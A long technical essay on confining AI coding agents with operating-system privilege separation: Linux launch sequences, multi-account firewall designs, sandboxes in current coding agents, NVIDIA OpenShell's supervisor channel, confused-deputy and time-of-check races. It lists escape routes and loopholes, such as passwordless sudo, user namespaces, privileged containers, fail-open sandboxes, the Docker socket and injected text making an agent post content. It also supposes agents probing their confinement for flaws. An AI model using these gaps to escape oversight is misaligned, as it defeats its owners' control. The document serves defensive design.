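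Agents also don't have a short, fixed list of requests. A login server needs a handful of privileged operations, but a general agent needs a shell, software packages and the network. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an agent's range of actions as open-ended, because agents combine tools as they go, visit arbitrary web addresses and produce operations without limit.

But most of those actions don't need privilege. After an OpenSSH login, the user can run any command, yet the monitor still accepts only a few types of request. A supervisor can likewise let the agent use a shell freely under a restricted account and accept only a few types of request for anything more. This keeps the control set safe, but it doesn't determine which rights the restricted account should have. OpenSSH could give the second child all of the user's rights because the user gave the commands, but an agent's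 owner usually wants the agent to have fewer rights than the owner does.

Deciding which permissions an agent needs is difficult because its task keeps changing. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on one issue in a project's issue tracker. It should only be able to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, but by then the agent has read text from strangers that could influence the new policy. Clearing its memory first would be safe but would lose useful context. Skills, which are add-on instructions for agents, don't determine the necessary permissions either. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending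 on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

An agent that installs packages often relies on a more privileged program to fetch them, so its real network access is whatever that program will fetch. This makes the agent's network access hard to restrict, a problem Chromium's developers also faced.

A supervisor outside the agent also lacks information about the program's internal state, which led Provos and colleagues to reject an external sandbox. Pirch and colleagues describe a group of products that run an existing agent inside a secured environment, because adding security to a finished agent is difficult and error-prone. These products have the same limitation, though choosing a better place for the check can help. For example, ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents cited by Christodorescu and colleagues, checks the messages sent to websites because a rule about mouse clicks would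 be almost meaningless.

OpenSSH's monitor follows a fixed table that anyone can read and test. A host daemon could instead have a second language model judge each of an agent's requests, since a model can take the task into account. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a model in this role has no precise specification, so nobody can prove that it enforces the intended policy, and that hostile input can mislead it. A model could still help draft the policy if an ordinary program enforces it.

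The most serious difference is that an agent can look for flaws itself. Some critics argue that a sufficiently capable agent will always find a weakness in whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that recent escapes exploited incomplete protections and do not show that containment is futile. It adds that narrowing a policy can only remove permitted actions, so an owner can tighten it without reopening old gaps. This holds only while the policy is enforced correctly, and a capable agent would look for errors in the enforcement.

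The older designs allowed for a hostile unprivileged process. Provos and colleagues assumed that the attacker had complete control of the child, and Barth and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew of an unpatched flaw. But an attacker had to find such a flaw and reach the machine, while an agent is already there and can test the boundary during any task. OpenStack's rule against restarting a crashed privileged process therefore matters more for agents, because an automatic restart would let the agent keep trying until something worked.

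## Starting the agent with its own account and fewer rights

OpenSSH's unprivileged child gives up its rights before it reads anything from the network. An agent should likewise lose the rights it doesn't need before it reads its first instruction. Linux has no single operation for this, so a launcher has to combine several kernel features, each covering something the others don't.

### A Linux launch in order

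Suppose a host daemon running as root is about to start a coding agent. It creates a child process, which restricts itself step by step and finally becomes the agent:

1. The daemon selects an account that an administrator has created for the agent alone. This account can't read the programmer's private files or write to anything in the control set. The child stays root for the moment, because the next two steps need root's powers.
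2. The child sets up the file view. It moves into a mount namespace, a private arrangement of the machine's folders, which contains the project, the system's programs and an empty temporary folder. It has no path to anything else, such as the programmer's keys. A process that can mount file systems could rearrange this view, so the child must lose that power next.
3. The child drops its capabilities, the separate portions of root's power, and switches account. It first empties its bounding set, which limits the capabilities it could gain later by running another program. No process can put a capability back into that set. The child then replaces its list of groups with the agent account's own and changes its account number, at which point the kernel clears the capabilities it still holds. Ubuntu's manual lists a specific capability for changing accounts at will, and without it the child can't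 switch back.
4. The child sets the no-new-privileges flag. Some program files have a mark, called set-user-ID, that makes them run with their owner's rights instead of the rights of whoever starts them. The best-known example is `sudo`, which runs commands as root. Once the flag is set, the kernel ignores these marks and any capabilities attached to program files. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, no process can clear the flag.
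5. The child applies Landlock rules. Landlock is a kernel feature that lets any process restrict itself, as Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*. The process names the kinds of action it wants controlled and then lists exceptions, such as reading and running files under `/usr`. The kernel denies every other action of those kinds. A process can add up to 16 layers of rules, all of which must permit an action, but it can never remove a layer.
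6. The child installs a seccomp filter, a short program that the kernel runs on every system call. The filter can refuse a call outright, for instance the one that loads new code into the kernel. If several filters disagree, the most restrictive answer wins, so later filters can only tighten the limits.
7. The child tells the kernel to replace its code with the agent program. The restrictions stay in place.

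Every command and subprocess that the agent starts inherits all of these restrictions.

Steps 2, 5 and 6 overlap, but none of them can replace the other two. Salaün notes that namespaces were not designed for access control and lack fine-grained rules. Landlock can distinguish between reading, running, creating and shortening a file, and restrict network ports. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that filtering system calls "isn't a sandbox". A filter can read a call's number and raw arguments but not the text an argument points to, so it can't tell one file name from another. It also has to check which calling convention a program uses, because the same number can mean different calls in different conventions.

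### Why the order matters

The child completes the steps that need root's powers before it leaves root's account, because it can't recover those powers afterward. These steps include trimming its bounding set and choosing its groups.

An ordinary process must set the no-new-privileges flag before the kernel will let it use Landlock or seccomp. Without this rule, the process could impose its filter on a more privileged program. For example, if a hostile filter stopped a set-user-ID program from giving up root after it started, the program might continue as root and do work its author intended for an ordinary account.

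Landlock is applied after the file view is set up, because a process under Landlock's file rules can't mount anything. The seccomp filter goes last, since a strict filter could block the calls that set up the other restrictions. It must still allow the call that starts the agent.

A launcher can do these steps in the right order and still leave the agent with too much access. Landlock doesn't apply to files that were already open, so the launcher has to close every file the agent doesn't need. By default, Landlock's rules cover only the thread that applies them and that thread's children. A program that is already running several threads needs an option, added in version 8 of Landlock's interface, that restricts them all at once.

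### What a shared account allows

If the launcher ran both the agent and the supervisor under the programmer's account, the agent could overwrite the supervisor's files or kill its process. It could often also read and change the supervisor's memory through the kernel's debugging interface. Making the policy file read-only wouldn't help, because the agent would be running as the file's owner and could change the permissions back.

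Landlock prevents some of this interference even under a shared account. A process under Landlock can't debug a process outside its own restrictions, and since version 6 a rule can stop it from sending signals to outside processes. But Salaün lists several file operations that Landlock can't yet restrict, including changing a file's permissions or owner. Even if Landlock prevents an agent from writing to the policy file, the agent could still make the file writable for other accounts. A seccomp filter could block all permission changes, but this would break build tools that mark their output as executable. A separate account avoids the problem, because only root and a file's owner can change its permissions.

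A separate account is less convenient because the agent and the programmer have to edit each other's files. An administrator can solve this by putting both accounts in a group that has write access to the project folder. The group should not have write access to anything in the control set.

### One machine, three accounts

Two accounts may not be enough when the agent's network access is limited. Waldrep's *The Three-UID Containment Pattern for AI Agents on Linux* describes a workstation where an agent may use the internet only through a filtering proxy. Waldrep develops such a proxy, but the argument applies to any similar product.

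The Linux firewall can allow or block an outgoing connection based on the account of the process that opened it. The programmer needs the internet for ordinary work, and the proxy needs it to make connections on the agent's behalf. If the agent shared an account with either of them, a rule that blocked the agent would block them too, so the agent needs a third account.

Waldrep's firewall rules work as follows:

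| Account | Connections within the machine | Direct internet connections |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Allowed | Allowed |
| Proxy | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent | Allowed | Blocked |

To download a package, the agent connects to the proxy on the same machine. The proxy checks the request and opens the outside connection under its own account. If the agent tries to connect directly, the kernel drops the traffic.

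To start the agent, the person runs a launcher script through `sudo`. A rule lets them do this without a password, but only for that script and only to switch to the agent's account. Passwordless rules are often dangerous, but this one is fairly safe because the agent's account has fewer rights. The launcher must set the no-new-privileges flag after `sudo` has switched accounts. `sudo` is a set-user-ID program, so the switch would fail if the flag were already set.

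Waldrep recommends testing the result from every account. The person and the proxy should reach an outside site directly. The agent should fail to reach it directly but succeed through the proxy.

The published rules are looser than necessary in two ways. They let the agent connect to every service on the machine, and some local services trust any local connection. An administrator could instead allow only the proxy's port. The rules also accept traffic from any account they don't mention, so a process running under a fourth account would have unrestricted access. Blocking by default and listing the permitted accounts would fix this, but each system service that needs the network would then need its own entry.

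### How current coding agents do it

Coding agents mostly rely on a sandbox on Linux and macOS instead of creating a separate account. According to their documentation, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, use similar tools on these two systems but differ greatly on Windows.

| Product | Linux | macOS | Windows without a Linux layer | If the Linux sandbox can't start |
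|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | bubblewrap | Seatbelt | Own accounts and firewall rules, or a weaker fallback | Warning at start-up |
| Claude Code | bubblewrap | Seatbelt | No sandbox | Commands run unconfined by default |
| Zed | bubblewrap | Seatbelt | No sandbox | Commands may run unconfined, with a warning |

**Linux.** Bubblewrap is a small program that starts a command inside new namespaces, which give the command its own view of the machine's files and processes. Claude Code also gives sandboxed commands a network namespace with no outside connection, so they can reach the network only through a relay to a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and checks the name of each site. This has much the same effect as Waldrep's firewall rule but doesn't need a third account.

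Bubblewrap normally depends on user namespaces, which let an ordinary account hold capabilities that apply only inside the namespace. Attackers have often exploited kernel bugs that those capabilities expose, so Ubuntu restricts user namespaces through AppArmor, a Linux security system. OpenAI suggests a command that lifts the restriction for the entire machine. Anthropic and Zed instead recommend an AppArmor profile that exempts bubblewrap. The profile is the better choice because it keeps the restriction on every other program.

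Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS. The agent program writes a profile that lists what a command may do, and the operating system enforces it on the command and its child processes. The main difficulty is that macOS has background services that start programs on request, and those programs don't inherit the sandbox. Zed blocks access to these services. Claude Code blocks Apple Events, the messages one application uses to control another. Users can allow them so that certain tools work, but Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can then launch other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt.

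Wiesen explains that OpenAI considered and rejected three existing Windows features for Codex. AppContainer suits applications whose file needs are known in advance, unlike those of a coding agent. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, can't work directly on the user's files and isn't available in the Home edition. Integrity levels, which rank programs by trust level, would have required labelling the project folder as low-trust, allowing every other low-trust program on the machine to write to it.

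OpenAI built its own sandbox from more basic parts. Windows checks each write by a sandboxed command twice, first against the user's account and then against an additional identity that exists only for the sandbox and has write access to the project folder and little else. Wiesen's team found this adequate for files, but Windows firewall rules can't target that identity. A rule against `python.exe` would have blocked network access for the user's own Python programs, and a rule against the user's account would have blocked it for everything the user ran.

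The solution was the same as Waldrep's. In a redesign that InfoQ (2026) covered in June, Codex creates two local accounts. Firewall rules block network access for one but not the other. To run a command, Codex starts a helper program under the sandbox account, and the helper adds the write restrictions and starts the command. As on Linux, the account change has to come before the restrictions, because Windows wouldn't let Codex start a restricted process directly in another account.

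Windows normally keeps users out of each other's folders, so the set-up program grants the new accounts read access to the user's personal folder and several system folders. It also encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where the sandbox accounts can't read them. These passwords belong in the control set, because a command running in the offline account could use the other account's password to regain network access.

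Creating accounts and firewall rules takes administrator approval, which some companies don't allow. OpenAI keeps the earlier version as a fallback for machines at those companies and describes it as weaker. It still restricts file writes, but programs can bypass its network limit.

Users of Claude Code and Zed on Windows need the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs inside Windows. The sandbox is weaker there than on an ordinary Linux machine. WSL lets a Linux command start a Windows program, which would run outside the sandbox. Claude Code can block this only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter. On Linux, Zed keeps hold of the exact file or folder that the user approved, so nobody can substitute another one, but WSL doesn't guarantee this for projects stored on the Windows drive. Zed's developers tried to exploit the gap and failed, but the editor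 still displays a warning. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, avoids both problems by running in a full virtual machine on Windows and macOS, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

Even a working sandbox may cover only part of the agent process. Zed's sandbox covers the terminal and a tool that fetches web pages. In Claude Code, hooks and local tool servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Anthropic therefore says the sandbox isn't sufficient on its own for fully unattended runs.

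### Whether the supervisor needs root

Developers disagree about whether a root daemon should start and supervise the agent. Such a daemon can do more than an ordinary program, but a bug in it could give the agent control of the whole machine. Because of this risk, Zed refuses to use versions of bubblewrap that are set-user-ID programs running as root. Zed's sandbox doesn't need root, and a root version of bubblewrap would have to process arguments that the model had partly influenced.

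*Sandlock* makes the most detailed case for working without root. Its developers, Wang and Zheng, argue that programmers often can't use administrator rights freely, and that containers start too slowly for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. Their sandbox, about 7,000 lines of Rust code, divides the rules into two groups.

It turns every rule it can decide in advance, such as which folders a command may write to, into Landlock rules or a seccomp filter. The kernel enforces these without consulting the supervisor. Other rules depend on what the command does while it runs, such as which web address it contacts. For these, the seccomp filter pauses the system call and passes it to the supervisor, which runs in the parent process. The confined command can't start until the supervisor is ready. If the supervisor later disappears, the kernel rejects the calls that would have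 gone to it.

Salaün warns against using an ordinary process to enforce rules on kernel resources, because of race conditions. A command might request a connection to a permitted address, wait for the supervisor to approve it, and then change the address in memory before the kernel reads it. *Sandlock* prevents this by copying the address once, checking the copy, and using it to make the connection itself. When it can't prevent such a race, it denies the call.

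The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a task. Installing packages requires the network, but running the tests afterwards usually doesn't, so the supervisor can withdraw network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng caution that a program's name is only a signal for such changes, since hostile code can rename a tool.

They measured the costs on a computer with a six-core laptop processor and 8 GB of memory:

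| Test | No sandbox | *Sandlock* | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up of a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times *Sandlock*'s time |
| Redis database, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unconfined rate |
| Redis database, reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the unconfined rate |
| Network round trip, when the supervisor checks each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

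The Redis results show that the kernel's own checks add almost no overhead. The test barely measures the supervisor's overhead, because it used *Sandlock*'s default static rules. The network test does involve the supervisor, which nearly tripled the round-trip time. This would barely slow an agent, since a request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

The evidence for security is weaker. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file and contacting a forbidden site, and all ten worked as intended. These checks confirm that the rules work as written, but nobody in the study tried to defeat them. The design also depends on the kernel having no exploitable flaws. The design's memory limit counts the memory a command requests through certain system calls, which is adequate for accidents but not for a program trying to exhaust the machine. Wang and Zheng recommend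 cgroups, the kernel's own resource limits, for such programs, and a small virtual machine for hostile code from several customers.

An unprivileged parent can therefore restrict file and network access for the processes it starts, but it can't give them a separate account. Its restrictions also pass only from parent to child. Some programs on a Linux machine, such as the job scheduler, start jobs on request. If the agent can submit a job to one of them, the job won't inherit the restrictions, because it isn't the agent's descendant. A firewall rule based on the agent's account would still apply if the scheduler ran the job under that account. The parent can block access to these programs, but its developer has to know about all of them.

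Root may be necessary only some of the time. Codex on Windows asks for administrator approval once, to create the accounts and firewall rules, and then runs as an ordinary program. In Waldrep's design, an administrator installs the firewall rules, the kernel enforces them, and the proxy runs under an ordinary account. In daily use, only `sudo` runs as root, briefly, to switch accounts. A root daemon that stays running is worth its risk mainly when accounts or firewall rules must change between tasks. On a single programmer's machine, a privileged set-up followed by unprivileged Landlock and seccomp rules would provide most of the benefit.

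### How privilege returns

Starting the agent with fewer rights can fail to restrict it if it later finds another source of rights. These sources are mostly ordinary conveniences that somebody set up for a different purpose.

Many developers let `sudo` run commands without a password, and cloud machines often come configured this way. An agent running under such an account can become root and undo the account switch and the firewall rules. The fix is to leave the agent's account out of `sudo`'s rules and set the no-new-privileges flag, which stops `sudo` from working for the agent at all. A rule in the agent program that blocks commands beginning with `sudo` is a poor substitute. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a 2026 UT Austin slide deck, classes such rules as guardrails against accidents because they don't restrict subprocesses. If the agent needs an operation that requires administrator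 rights, the supervisor can offer it as one narrow function, as OpenStack's privsep was designed to do.

Other set-user-ID programs carry the same risk as `sudo`, and the flag disables their special rights too. But a launcher running as root can apply Landlock without setting the flag, and its developer may forget to set it. Salaün warns that a set-user-ID program could then run with high privileges under restrictions it wasn't written for, which might turn it into a confused deputy. Version 11 of Landlock's interface has an option that sets the flag automatically when the rules take effect. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the flag governs only rights gained by starting a program. A process can still receive an open file from a more privileged one, so the supervisor must check what it hands over.

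An ordinary process can also gain a full set of capabilities by creating a user namespace, though they apply only inside it. They don't give the process root's power over the rest of the machine, but they let it use parts of the kernel that it otherwise couldn't, and a flaw in those parts might let it escape. The no-new-privileges flag doesn't prevent this. Since version 12, Landlock can restrict both the creation of namespaces and the use of capabilities, and Salaün advises restricting the two together. On older kernels, a seccomp filter or Ubuntu's AppArmor restriction can serve instead.

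Group membership is easy to overlook because it is separate from the account number. Linux distributions use groups to grant access to raw disks, system logs and administrator commands, and membership in the group for a container daemon can amount to root access. An agent gets these rights if an administrator added its account to such a group, or if the launcher changes the account number but keeps its own groups. The launcher should replace its whole group list before it switches accounts, and the administrator should check which groups the agent's account belongs to.

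Containers can also have too much privilege. Docker and similar tools have a privileged mode that gives a container nearly all of root's capabilities and access to the host's devices, so root inside the container has almost the same power as root outside. People sometimes turn it on because a tool fails without it. Bubblewrap, for example, can't complete its normal set-up in an unprivileged container. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for this case, which exposes information about the container's other processes. Anthropic recommends it only where the outer container already provides the necessary isolation. Using the weaker mode is still safer than using a privileged container, because the outer boundary stays intact. The agent should also run under an ordinary account inside the container, with only the capabilities its task needs.

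Finally, a launcher may start the agent without restrictions because a kernel feature is missing. In Landlock's documentation, Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program checks which version of Landlock the kernel supports and drops any rule that version doesn't support. On a kernel with version 3, for example, the program would drop all its network rules, and on a kernel without Landlock the sample code prints a message and carries on. This is sensible for a document viewer, whose developer wants to protect users as far as their kernels allow, but dangerous for an agent whose owner has turned off approval prompts because a sandbox was supposed to be there. *Sandlock*, by contrast, will not run on any kernel older than Linux 6.12, which introduced version 6 of Landlock.

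To make Claude Code fail closed, the user can turn on `failIfUnavailable`, which makes the program exit if its sandbox can't start. The user also has to turn off `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, because otherwise Claude Code can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve the retry, but approval is automatic if an existing rule permits the command. Even with both changes, commands that the user has listed as exceptions still run outside the sandbox.

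A product can also disable only the functions it can't confine. Grida's *Desktop agent authority* describes a desktop application whose Windows version doesn't yet have the confinement used on macOS and Linux. The Windows version gives the agent no shell and doesn't run external agents, but it still lets the agent work with local files through built-in functions. Grida acknowledges that this file access departs from its fail-closed rule.

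## The channel between agent and supervisor

An agent that starts with few rights can edit the project and run its tests, but some tasks need rights that the launcher took away. Suppose the details of the failing test are in an issue on a private GitHub project. Reading the issue requires a network connection and an access token. If the owner gives the agent both, it can connect to any site and use the token for anything the token permits. It is safer for the supervisor to keep both and fetch the issue when the agent requests it, so the agent needs a channel to the supervisor.

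The channel extends the agent's reach (R) to whatever the supervisor will change on request. Strict file permissions don't protect a policy file if the supervisor accepts requests to rewrite it. Any other privileged program that responds to the agent is also a channel, even if nobody designed it as one. For example, a service that fetches software packages played a part in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

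### The parts of OpenShell

OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four main components. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the same division but calls one of them, the broker, "the sandbox".

| Component | What it does | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Identifies users, stores policies and credentials, manages sandboxes | Yes |
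| Compute driver | Starts the sandbox and the supervisor separately, connects them, and blocks the sandbox's other network routes | Yes, to build the boundary, but it never decides on requests |
| Supervisor | Checks requests against the policy, adds credentials, opens approved connections | Yes |
| Broker | Runs the agent as its child process and forwards the agent's requests to the supervisor | No |

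The broker has to run beside the agent to intercept its system calls, and the two share an ordinary account. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, seccomp filters stop the agent from debugging other processes or reading their memory. To limit the damage if those filters fail, the broker holds no service credentials and makes no policy decisions. It can verify the supervisor's access token but can't create one.

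Abdollahi and colleagues go further and assume that the agent may control the broker and fabricate requests. The supervisor's checks on a request's destination and content would still work, because the supervisor opens the connection and sends the data. But the supervisor relies on the broker to identify the program that made the request, and a compromised broker could name the wrong one. A policy therefore shouldn't depend on the program's identity alone.

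The supervisor used to be more exposed. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside each sandbox, where it launched the agent, checked the network policy and handled credentials. An agent that broke out of its own restrictions would have been next to the component that enforced the rest. The current design moves the supervisor to a separate container or machine and leaves only the broker behind. The supervisor's token for the gateway lets it fetch policy, send logs and relay sessions, but not manage other sandboxes.

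### How a web request travels

Suppose the owner has stored a GitHub token with the gateway. The policy lets `curl`, a common program for fetching web addresses, read from GitHub's programming interface at `api.github.com`. The agent's request for the issue goes through these steps:

1. Before the agent starts, OpenShell puts a placeholder in the setting where programs look for the GitHub token. The placeholder is a string with no value outside OpenShell.
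2. The agent runs `curl` with the placeholder in the request. When `curl` tries to open a connection, a seccomp filter pauses the system call and notifies the broker. The broker finds out which program made the call from `/proc`, where the kernel publishes information about running processes.
3. The broker forwards the request to the supervisor over an authenticated connection.
4. The supervisor looks for a policy entry that matches the host, the port and the calling program. If it finds none, it refuses the connection. Otherwise it looks up the host's network address itself and checks that too.
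5. `curl` encrypts its traffic, so the supervisor has to decrypt the request to read it. OpenShell has already configured programs in the sandbox to accept certificates that the supervisor issues, which makes this possible. The supervisor then checks the request's method and path. It allows GET, the method for reading the issue, and refuses POST, the method for adding a comment.
6. The supervisor checks separately whether the token may go to this host, port and path. If so, it replaces the placeholder with the real token.
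7. The supervisor opens the connection to GitHub, sends the request and relays the reply to `curl`.

This limits the agent only if it has no other route to the network, a condition *AgentKernel* also sets. In Docker, the compute driver turns off networking for the agent's container. In a virtual machine, it provides no network device. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, a network rule blocks the other routes. Some Kubernetes installations don't enforce such rules, so NVIDIA tells operators to check that theirs does.

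The method check in step 5 blocks nothing by default. Unless the owner turns on inspection for the site, any method and path will pass. Even with inspection on, the default setting logs a violation such as the forbidden POST but still forwards it to GitHub, until the owner switches to blocking. NVIDIA recommends this setting for a trial period, because rules that block too much would interrupt the agent's work.

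The method also doesn't always reveal what a request does. Services that use GraphQL, a query language, put the operation in the request body, and OpenShell has separate rules for reading it there.

The program check also has a loophole. OpenShell accepts a connection if the policy lists either the calling program or any program that led to its launch. If the owner lists the agent program, every command the agent starts passes the check.

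### Hiding credentials from the agent

The agent has only a placeholder for the token, so it can't leak the token by printing it or sending it to a stranger. NVIDIA's *Providers* explains that permission to reach a site and permission to use a credential there are independent, and a request needs both. If the policy also allows uploads to another site, the agent can connect to that site, but the supervisor rejects any request there that contains the GitHub placeholder. It also rejects unknown, malformed or expired placeholders.

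Some services, such as Amazon's cloud, require a signature made with a secret key instead of a token. The supervisor can sign requests to them, much as OpenSSH's monitor signs messages for its unprivileged child. The gateway can also hold a long-lived secret and use it to obtain temporary credentials, so that even the supervisor never needs that secret.

The substitution works only when the supervisor can read the request as ordinary web traffic. Some services require the client's own certificate, which prevents the supervisor from decrypting the traffic. NVIDIA lets an owner exempt those connections from inspection, but the supervisor then can't insert credentials or check what the agent sends over them.

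Hiding a credential doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. OpenClaw, which offers a similar feature, warns that an agent can misuse a service it is authorised to use, and that a permitted service may send the credential back in its reply. OpenShell's proxy doesn't rewrite replies, so it wouldn't remove the credential. The owner should still create a token with as few permissions as the task allows.

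### Rules for the request interface

**The list of requests should be short and fixed.** Each type of request adds to R, and somebody has to review the privileged code that handles it. OpenShell's broker forwards connections and address lookups, and the seccomp filter blocks most other kinds of network access.

A channel with few request types can still give the agent broad power. In OpenParallax, which follows the *Parallax* design, the agent process can send its engine only one kind of message, a proposed tool call. If that call can contain any shell command, the agent can request anything the shell can do, and the protection depends on how well the engine judges commands. OpenStack's approved command for changing a file's owner was too broad for the same reason. A better measure than the number of request types is how much the supervisor would change in response to the worst request it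 accepts.

**The supervisor should treat every message from the agent as hostile.** It can't tell whether an injected instruction shaped a request, and a bug in the code that reads the request could give the agent the supervisor's rights. Abdollahi and colleagues require every trusted component to process the agent's input correctly, including requests that a working broker would never send. OpenShell also gives each connection its own stream within the channel, so that a slow download can't delay the commands that control the agent's processes.

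**The caller's identity should come from the kernel**, because a program can write any name in a message. OpenShell ignores the program path that a command claims for itself and uses what the broker observes in `/proc`. The first time it encounters each authorised program, it also records a digest, a short fingerprint of the program's contents. If the contents later change, it denies the connection. This doesn't protect against replacement before the first use, so the owner should also keep the folders that hold authorised programs read-only.

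OpenShell applies the same principle to the activity records an agent can send to its operator. The supervisor attaches the sandbox's identifier itself, so the agent can't file records under another sandbox's name.

**The agent should stop when the channel fails.** Otherwise, crashing the supervisor would remove the agent's limits. OpenShell doesn't start the agent until the supervisor has confirmed the boundary. If the connection later drops, the broker freezes the agent. If the supervisor doesn't reconnect within a time limit, OpenShell ends the agent's run.

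OpenParallax follows this rule only in part. Its agent process can't act without the engine, but if the kernel lacks the features its sandbox needs, the process starts unconfined and the program logs that it did.

### The confused deputy

A supervisor that identifies its caller correctly can still misuse its own rights. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

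Tymshare's compiler could write debugging output to a file that the user chose. Staff also gave it the right to write to files in its own directory so that it could collect statistics, but that directory also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it. The operating system permitted this because the compiler had the right to write there, even though the user didn't.

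Hardy considered several checks that the compiler might have made, and none would have worked. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to save output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse to write to its own directory either, since some users might have legitimate access to it. A special rule for the billing file would have left other sensitive files unprotected.

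The problem arose because the compiler had rights from two sources. It was supposed to use the user's rights for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which it was using. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sets of rights, and the call didn't cover the company's other kinds of permission.

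Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and grants access to it. (Linux capabilities are different; they are separate portions of root's power.) The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, describe a Unix version in which the launcher opens the output file with its own limited rights and passes the open file to the compiler. Hardy argued that lists of permissions can't solve the problem. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different.

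Like the compiler in "The Confused Deputy", a supervisor can be tricked into misusing its own rights whenever the agent can name something for it to act on. Suppose the supervisor saves a build log to a path the agent chooses. If it writes the log with its own rights, the agent can make it overwrite the policy file by giving that file's path. The supervisor can prevent this by requiring the agent to open the destination itself and pass over the open file, because the kernel checks the agent's rights when the agent opens it. Alternatively, the supervisor can always write logs to one fixed folder, so that the request contains no path.

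Network access creates the same risk. The supervisor may be able to reach a company's internal services, which the sandbox can't. If a permitted host name resolved to an internal address, the supervisor would connect to it on the agent's behalf. OpenShell therefore checks the address after looking it up, and always refuses addresses that refer to the machine itself and the range that cloud providers use to give their machines credentials. If the policy permits a pattern of host names, OpenShell also refuses other private addresses unless the owner has listed them. But it accepts them if the policy names the host exactly, so an exact name can still lead to an internal service. The rule that ties each credential to particular sites reduces the related risk that the agent could direct the supervisor to send a token elsewhere.

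These measures don't help if the agent already has permission for the harmful action. If an agent is allowed to comment on GitHub issues, a stranger can inject text that makes it post whatever they want, and the supervisor will relay the comment because the action is permitted. The agent is then the confused deputy, because it uses its owner's rights on the stranger's behalf.

### When a request changes after the check

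A correct check can still fail if something changes between the check and the action. *Sandlock*'s supervisor avoids this for network addresses by copying the address, checking the copy, and using that copy to make the connection itself. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, which documents the feature for pausing system calls, explains why the copy is necessary.

When a call pauses, the supervisor can supply a result itself, in which case the kernel never runs the original call, or it can tell the kernel to continue. If the kernel continues, it reads the arguments from the agent's memory, where another part of the agent process may have changed them since the supervisor checked them. According to the manual, the feature therefore can't implement a security policy on its own, and the supervisor should reply "continue" only if another mechanism would block the call if its arguments became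 unsafe.

*Sandlock* and OpenShell both use the feature to enforce policy, but each addresses the manual's objection. *Sandlock* never uses the "continue" reply for network calls that need its approval. In OpenShell, the compute driver also blocks direct connections, regardless of what the broker does. The manual also warns that an agent might override the pauses by adding its own seccomp filter, and OpenShell prevents its agents from adding any.

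Starting a program is harder to protect. The supervisor can't start the program on the agent's behalf, because the calling process has to become the new program. The kernel must therefore continue the original call. If the owner wants to inspect a command's arguments first, *Sandlock* freezes every thread and process that could change the memory holding them, then reads the arguments. If it can't freeze them all, it denies the call. It doesn't inspect file paths this way, and leaves path rules to Landlock.

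Memory is only one of the things that can change:

| What the supervisor checks | What may change afterwards | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An argument in the agent's memory | The contents of that memory | Copy it once, check the copy and act from the copy |
| A host name | The address it refers to | Look it up once and connect to the address that passed the check |
| A file path | The file it leads to | Open the file, check it and keep using the open file |
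| A process number | The process it belongs to | Confirm that the request is still waiting before using anything read from the process |

*Sandlock* looks up permitted host names when the sandbox starts and uses those addresses throughout the run. This rules out patterns such as "any site ending in example.com", because the supervisor needs a complete list of names in advance. OpenShell looks up names as requests arrive, which is more flexible but requires it to check each resulting address.

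File paths are a problem because a path may pass through a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. Zed points out that an agent with write access to a folder can create a link there to a place it can't write to. For this reason, Zed's editor keeps the approved file or folder open. OpenClaw follows any links before deciding whether a container may use a host folder, and checks the real destination against its list of forbidden locations. This catches links that exist at the time of the check, but the path can still be changed to lead elsewhere before the container daemon uses it. Keeping the file or folder open is safer where the operating system supports it.

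If a process exits while the supervisor is examining its request, the kernel may give its process number to a new process, and the supervisor could then read the wrong program's memory. A process can also abandon a paused call and reuse the memory for something else. According to the Linux manual, the supervisor must check after each read, and before using the data, that the call is still waiting.

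### The control socket of a container daemon

Developers often give agents access to the Docker socket, a far more powerful channel than OpenShell's. Many projects start a database or another service in a container before they run their tests, so an agent that runs the tests needs a way to create containers. Programs do this by sending requests to the Docker daemon through its Unix socket, a connection point that appears as a file.

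Docker's security documentation states that the daemon runs as root unless the owner chooses otherwise, and that only trusted users should control it. This is because a standard feature lets the daemon share any folder on the host, including the top of the file system, with a new container, without limiting what the container may do to it. Anyone who can send requests to the daemon can therefore change any file on the host, including everything in the control set. This doesn't require a bug in the daemon or a false identity, because the daemon doesn't limit callers to the files that their own accounts could change.

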